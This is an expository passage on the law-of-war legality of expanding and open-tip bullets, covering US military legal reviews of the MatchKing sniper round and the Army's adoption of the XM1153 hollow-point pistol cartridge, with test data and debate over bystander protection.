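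### Whether expanding bullets would spare civilians in war

The police's concern about bystanders applies to armies too, especially in cities. The Army lawyer who wrote for Just Security argued that jacketed bullets had injured civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan by ricocheting or by passing through people and even buildings. Soldiers also complained that their standard 5.56 mm round often went straight through an enemy without putting him out of the fight, so they fired more bullets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons to minimise civilian harm. In the lawyer's view, expanding ammunition would help the United States do that.

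The strict reply is that the duty to take precautions applies to a choice among lawful weapons and cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* adds that the law of war does not seem to let an army reduce the risk to civilians by wounding combatants more severely. The International Court of Justice called both the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering "cardinal principles" without ranking them.

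This reply works only if a separate ban on expanding bullets exists. Under the American test, sparing the family in the next room is a serious reason for the extra injury, and it would be odd to disregard that reason in a body of law that exists largely to protect civilians.

It is much less clear how many civilians the bullets would save. The Army lawyer gave no figures. In the New York numbers, only a third of the injured bystanders were hit by a bullet that had passed through someone else, and soldiers in a firefight probably miss at least as often as police do. Hollow-points also penetrate cover and body armour less well. The bystander argument is therefore strongest for close fighting indoors against people without armour, which is roughly what a hostage rescue involves.

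### Hostage rescue and counter-terrorism

US forces have used expanding bullets in counter-terrorism and hostage-rescue operations, and according to the Manual some of these took place during armed conflicts. The battlefield ban clearly does not apply if criminals with no link to either side take hostages in a country at war, because the rescue is law enforcement, whether police or soldiers carry it out.

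Deciding which rules apply is harder when the hostage-takers belong to the enemy's forces. Soldiers could attack them as combatants, which rules out expanding bullets, or treat the rescue as a police operation, which allows expanding bullets but limits killing much more tightly. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* follows the legal scholar Nils Melzer in choosing the police rules, because the main purpose is to free the hostages and not to gain a military advantage. This relies on the principle that a rule made for the specific situation prevails over a general one.

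The two sets of rules treat delay differently. Suppose the captors threaten to execute everyone unless the government meets their demands. Under the rules for combat, attackers weigh the value of defeating the captors against the number of hostages an attack might kill, but not the number who will die if nobody attacks. Under human rights law, the state must count those deaths too, because it has a duty to protect people under its jurisdiction from violence by others.

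This reasoning could apply far beyond hostage rescue, since soldiers often protect civilians. A soldier in an occupied town may have to fight resistance forces and stop an attack on a shopkeeper on the same day. He would have to use jacketed bullets for the first and could use expanding ones for the second, so he would have to know which situation he was in before he fired. The article calls this unworkable. It proposes limiting expanding bullets to planned special operations to protect civilians in imminent danger, where commanders can decide the purpose and the ammunition beforehand. Soldiers in these operations would have to follow police rules on lethal force.

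That limit is sensible, but it allows less than the Manual's phrase "counter-terrorism" suggests. On the article's reasoning, a raid to kill a militant commander in his sleep would not qualify, because it serves a military purpose even if the government calls him a terrorist. Fighting enemy troops to recover a downed pilot would not qualify for the same reason.

Trobec reports that some states and legal writers seem to accept an exception for armed forces in "police like" operations. The second part of his study also discusses an exception for counterinsurgency, which could be far wider than one for hostage rescue. Troops fighting insurgents may patrol among civilians for years, and on most patrols nobody can know in advance whether the next shot will be police work or combat.

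## How US military lawyers approved open-tip and hollow-point ammunition

US military lawyers have approved two kinds of bullet with an opening in the nose. In 1985 they cleared a target bullet for snipers because it does not expand easily. Thirty years later they told the Army that it could seek a pistol bullet designed to expand. The bullets look alike, but the legal arguments for them are very different.

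### What a legal review examines

A legal review is a government's formal examination of whether a new weapon complies with the law of war. According to Adams's *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War*, the Pentagon made these reviews compulsory in 1974, after criticism of American weapons in Vietnam, including the small-calibre M16 rifle. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) set the reviewing lawyer three questions. Is the weapon, used as the military means to use it, calculated to cause superfluous injury? Is it indiscriminate by nature? Does a specific rule of law ban weapons of its class? The lawyer may also recommend training or rules of engagement, but cannot impose such conditions alone.

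In the Army, a weapon's developer must send the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior uniformed lawyer, a description of the weapon's mission and its intended effect on the target. The Judge Advocate General can ask the Surgeon General and others for more information.

The lawyers consider a bullet's purpose, its construction, its behavior in a tissue simulant and how its wounds compare with those of ammunition already in service. The usual simulant is a block of 10% gelatin at four degrees Celsius. Colonel Martin Fackler, an Army surgeon, calibrated it to reproduce the crushing and stretching seen in living tissue. Parks (2012) reports in *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition* that the FBI's ballistics laboratory runs independent tests for the military's reviews. Since 2003, examiners have also cut the bullets open.

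The comparison with existing ammunition is the weakest part of this method, because a new bullet passes if it wounds no worse than an old one, even if no one ever showed that the old one was acceptable.

Most of what is public about these reviews comes from Parks, who wrote the important ones and then became their historian and main defender. NDIA's *Hathcock Award Nominee*, a nomination for a sniping award, praises him because he "approved every request for small arms weapons and/or ammunition" put to him. That is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on his judgment, though it doesn't show that his opinions were wrong.

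### The MatchKing

Sierra Bullets, an American manufacturer, introduced the MatchKing in the 1950s for target shooting. Makers of ordinary jacketed bullets form the jacket from the tip towards the base. Sierra inserts the lead through the front and then shapes the nose around it, which gives better control and more consistent bullets. The process leaves a hole in the tip less than 0.030 inches (0.76 mm) wide, according to the Small Arms Defense Journal. Sierra kept the nose as narrow as it could to reduce drag.

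Sierra nevertheless sold the bullet as a "boat tail hollow point" (a boat tail is a tapered base). In September 1980 the Army Marksmanship Unit, which shoots in competitions, asked whether it could use the MatchKing. Parks approved it for competition a week later. In his review he called the bullet "open point" to avoid the legal associations of "hollow point", and it was later named "open-tip match". He also suggested that a request for combat use would probably succeed. The unit never made one, and the ammunition was packed in boxes marked "Not for Combat Use".

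The MatchKing differs physically from a hunting bullet, though a lawyer who renames a product while approving it invites suspicion. Parks compared it with Sierra's GameKing, a hunting bullet with a larger opening, a larger cavity in the core and cuts in the jacket to help it spread. Sierra advised customers not to hunt with the MatchKing because it had designed the bullet without considering what happened after impact.

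The best evidence that the MatchKing did not expand easily came from Fackler, a wound specialist. In 1985 the marksmanship unit asked for his help, and he fired the bullet into gelatin. It behaved so much like the standard M80 ball round that he suggested widening the hole in its tip to improve its effect. The Army rejected the suggestion. Fackler is unlikely to have made it if the bullet already opened easily.

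Parks wrote the combat opinion in September 1985 on his own initiative and coordinated it with the State Department and the Navy and Air Force lawyers. The version in general circulation carries that date but cites a 1989 article, so at least some of its text was written later. Parks acknowledged that the MatchKing sometimes breaks up in the body, but found little difference from other military rifle bullets and noted that some foreign ball ammunition broke up sooner. He also argued that a more accurate bullet is less likely to hit bystanders. In Army tests, the MatchKing was 36% more accurate than the previous match round at 300 metres and 32% more accurate at 600. The Marine Corps measured smaller gains of 28% and 20%.

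The opinion had little effect at first. In 1988 the Navy, apparently unaware of it, bought 280,000 MatchKings with closed tips, hoping this would make them lawful for combat. The Army did not request permission for its snipers to use the round until 12 October 1990, before the Gulf War, and the lawyers agreed the same day. The approval came late, and Parks could not confirm that anyone fired the round in that war. Reviews of other open-tip cartridges followed, from 5.56 mm up to .338 calibre.

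Confusion persisted into the Iraq war. In 2006 a civilian contractor at an Army supply point refused to give a sniper the open-tip M118LR round because the box was marked as not for combat, and told him to take belted M80 ball instead. An Army lawyer sided with the contractor and, when shown the 1997 review approving the round, objected that the review was nine years old. The sniper eventually got his ammunition. The warning was still on the box because nobody had told the company that printed the boxes to remove it. But the lawyer's reaction makes sense, given the Army training on hollow-points described in Just Security.

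### Does the argument depend on intent?

Parks could defend the MatchKing under the Declaration's own wording, because the gelatin tests indicated that it did not expand or flatten easily. One Swiss specialist described the bullet in 2001 as a "hollow point that doesn't perform like a hollow point". Small Arms Defense Journal reports that experts from the Netherlands and Switzerland, both parties to the Declaration, also considered open-tip ammunition lawful for snipers.

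The Declaration's example of a jacket that "does not entirely cover the core" makes sense only as an illustration of bullets that expand easily. An opponent could read it literally, but that reading would also outlaw much of the world's standard ammunition, because ordinary ball bullets often leave lead exposed at the base.

Parks went further than he needed to, though. He wrote that legality depends on "what a bullet is intended to do and its terminal ballistics", but the Declaration doesn't mention intentions, so a target bullet that mushroomed by accident would violate it. He also read the ban as covering only bullets designed to expand easily "at every distance", which the Declaration doesn't say either. An expanding bullet needs speed to open, so even a hunting bullet may stay closed at long range, and on Parks's reading that could take it outside the ban.

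None of this affected the result for the MatchKing, because its purpose and performance both supported approval. The additions matter for bullets that are designed for an acceptable purpose but cause more concerning wounds.

One possible example is the Mk 318, a 5.56 mm round that US Special Operations Command and the Marine Corps adopted in 2010. Its developers wanted a general combat bullet that could pass through car windows and doors and still work reliably in the body. Small Arms Defense Journal reports that one other government also reviewed it favourably. But *Warfare Is Deadly Bullets Oughta Be Too* (2011) asserts that the bullet "tends to flatten and expand" in flesh, and that no document approved by Pentagon lawyers mentions this. The article gives no test results, so this is weak evidence. If it is correct, the bullet falls within the Declaration's wording, even if there was a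 good reason to develop it.

### The cartridge that lost its approval

In 2003 the 5th Special Forces Group proposed a new 6.8 mm rifle cartridge. After tests at the FBI laboratory, the Army's lawyers prepared a favourable review. They also asked the laboratory to cut open bullets from the production run. The examiners found a deep cavity that the original test ammunition lacked, and the lawyers withdrew their approval.

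Parks tells this story under the heading "Trust but verify". It is the best evidence that the reviews were more than a formality. It also qualifies his remark that legal reviews have no "shelf life", because an approval, even if it never expires, covers only the bullet that the lawyers examined.

The case also shows that construction still mattered to lawyers who said they judged bullets by purpose and effect. Parks mentions no second gelatin test in which the production bullet expanded. The lawyers may have rejected it because of the cavity alone, or because they had no valid test data for the bullet that soldiers would receive. Either way, they rejected the cartridge even though the special forces' purpose had not changed.

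### The Army asks for a new pistol

On 8 July 2015, shortly after the Law of War Manual appeared, the Army met pistol makers at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey to discuss the Modular Handgun System, a replacement for its M9 pistol. The U.S. Army's *Army looks for new pistol* (2015) reports that more than 20 companies attended and learned that they could now offer ammunition other than ball.

Richard Jackson explained the decision. He was special assistant to the Judge Advocate General for the law of war, the post Parks had taken up in 1979. Jackson told the companies that police and military law enforcement routinely used expanding bullets, and that allowing them would give soldiers "a more accurate and lethal handgun". According to the Washington Times (2015), he also argued that few states had signed the Declaration and that a bullet that stays in its target will not hit someone in the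 next room. If hollow-points satisfied human rights standards for police, he asked, "why are we applying those standards on the battlefield?"

Soldiers' wider freedom to kill answers that question. His point about bystanders is stronger, at least under the Manual's test of superfluous injury.

The Army awarded the pistol contract to SIG Sauer on 19 January 2017, with Winchester supplying the ammunition. The full-size pistol was the XM17 and the compact version was the XM18. The XM1152 ball cartridge has a 115-grain (7.5-gram) full metal jacket bullet with a flattened nose, and the XM1153 "special purpose" cartridge has a 147-grain (9.5-gram) hollow-point bullet. The X in these designations marks an experimental item.

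The U.S. Army's *Exhibit P-40, Budget Line Item Justification* (2016) assigns the ball cartridge to use against enemy personnel, training and force protection, and the hollow-point to situations in which soldiers must limit over-penetration "to reduce collateral damage". The hollow-point's purpose here is narrower than the lethality Jackson advertised, and much easier to defend. It would not justify loading hollow-points for every patrol on the grounds that they stop people faster.

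The hollow-point is less powerful than the ball round. American Rifleman's *M1152 & M1153* (2019) measured its energy at 15 feet as 302 foot-pounds (409 joules), against 449 foot-pounds (609 joules) for the ball. But a hollow-point that stops in the body transfers all its energy there, and the ball bullet would have to lose two thirds of its own energy in the body to match that.

### Why the pistol decision goes further

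The pistol decision differed from the earlier approval of open-tip bullets mainly because the XM1153 expands, although American Rifleman's *U.S. XM17 MHS* (2017) likened the two. Parks approved the MatchKing because it was not an expanding bullet. He defined a lawful "hollow point" as one "not designed to open or expand easily in soft tissue", and the XM1153 fails that definition. Nobody could clear it by cutting it open or firing it into gelatin, because those tests would only confirm that it expands.

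The approval of the XM1153 therefore rests on the American view that no separate ban on expanding bullets exists. A Dutch lawyer could accept the MatchKing opinion and still uphold the whole Declaration, but could not do the same with the XM1153 for a war that the Declaration covers.

The decision also appears to go beyond what Parks had in mind. He thought lawyers should judge expanding bullets case by case, and according to Adams he expected that the nature of these bullets would limit them to "exceptional circumstances" and operations planned in advance. The Army instead bought the hollow-point as one of two live rounds for its standard pistol. The practical difference may be small if commanders keep strictly to the stated use, but a soldier who carries both rounds has to choose between them before knowing who will be behind the target.

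### Do hollow-points jam?

One old explanation for why armies avoided expanding bullets is that the bullets made weapons malfunction. *XM17/XM18 MHS*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, gives relevant figures from 2017. Testers measured the average number of rounds the new pistols fired between stoppages, which are malfunctions that a soldier can clear on the spot. The requirement was 2,000 rounds. The following year's edition gives the results of a retest after SIG Sauer had modified the pistol.

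| Pistol and round | Rounds between stoppages, 2017 | Rounds between stoppages, retest |
|---|---|---|
| XM17, ball | 343 | 1,566 |
| XM17, hollow-point | 1,923 | 1,880 |
| XM18, ball | 197 | 3,185 |
| XM18, hollow-point | 2,155 | 7,833 |

The two columns are based on different statistical methods, so it is more useful to compare rounds within the same test. The hollow-point did better in every test, by a factor of more than five in 2017.

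Reliability was much worse when troops did the shooting. In a trial at Fort Bragg, 132 shooters from all the services fired only hollow-points and had a stoppage every 336 rounds with the full-size pistol and every 229 with the compact. Most often the slide failed to lock open after the last shot, and many shooters said their grip had pressed the catch. Without those cases, there was a stoppage every 708 rounds with the full-size pistol and every 950 with the compact, still well short of 2,000. The testers had left out ball ammunition because of its earlier problems, so the trial did not compare the two types of round.

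The old claim does not hold for this pistol, at least on the test stand. The pistol seems to have been at fault, rather than ball ammunition in general, since SIG Sauer changed the magazine, the slide and some internal parts, while Winchester did not change the cartridges. Results from a modern pistol are also weak evidence about machine guns, which were Parks's main example.

### Approval, issue and use

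In May 2017, four months after the contract, the Army had legal clearance for this type of ammunition but not for the particular bullet. Colonel Brian Stehle, who managed the Army's soldier weapons programmes, said the Army needed a law-of-war determination on "the specific ammunition" before fielding it. He was "very confident" of the result.

The Army probably completed that determination. In November 2017 it cleared the pistols for conditional release with both rounds, and by Stehle's account it could not properly have done so without the determination. American Rifleman wrote in 2019 that Army lawyers had found hollow-points compatible with the Declaration, but it based this on Stehle's earlier remark about hollow-points in general. The determination on the XM1153 does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the wounds the round causes or whether they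 recommended limits on its use.

There is less evidence that soldiers received the hollow-point. The 101st Airborne Division was due to receive the pistol first, but a unit can have the pistol and load it only with ball. By April 2019 the cartridges' designations no longer included the X for experimental, and American Rifleman cited Army reports that soldiers in operational areas were receiving the new ammunition with their pistols. It did not name the units or give separate numbers for the hollow-point. The Army's 2016 budget document lists about 6.5 million cartridges for the new pistol in fiscal year 2015, but combines ball, hollow-point, blank and dummy rounds in one total.

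The Army was still buying from this family of cartridges a decade later. HigherGov's *CTG, Handgun, All Types*, a summary of the budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists the M1153 as a round for situations requiring less collateral damage. The request was $7.75 million for all handgun ammunition.

No combat use of the M1153 is publicly documented. American Rifleman reported in 2019 that the Army had disclosed no specific instances, and that special operations troops had already been using .45-calibre hollow-points for some time. That earlier use is evidence of American practice with expanding bullets, but not of practice with the M1153 or by ordinary soldiers.

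The Army expected foreign criticism and, according to The Truth About Guns' *U.S. Army Switching to Hollow Point Ammunition*, planned to reply that the countries complaining gave hollow-points to their own police. No formal protest by another government seems to be on the public record, though some may have objected privately. Silence can count as acceptance of a legal claim only if governments were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In this case the plan had been announced, but the legal opinion was unpublished and there was no known shooting to protest.
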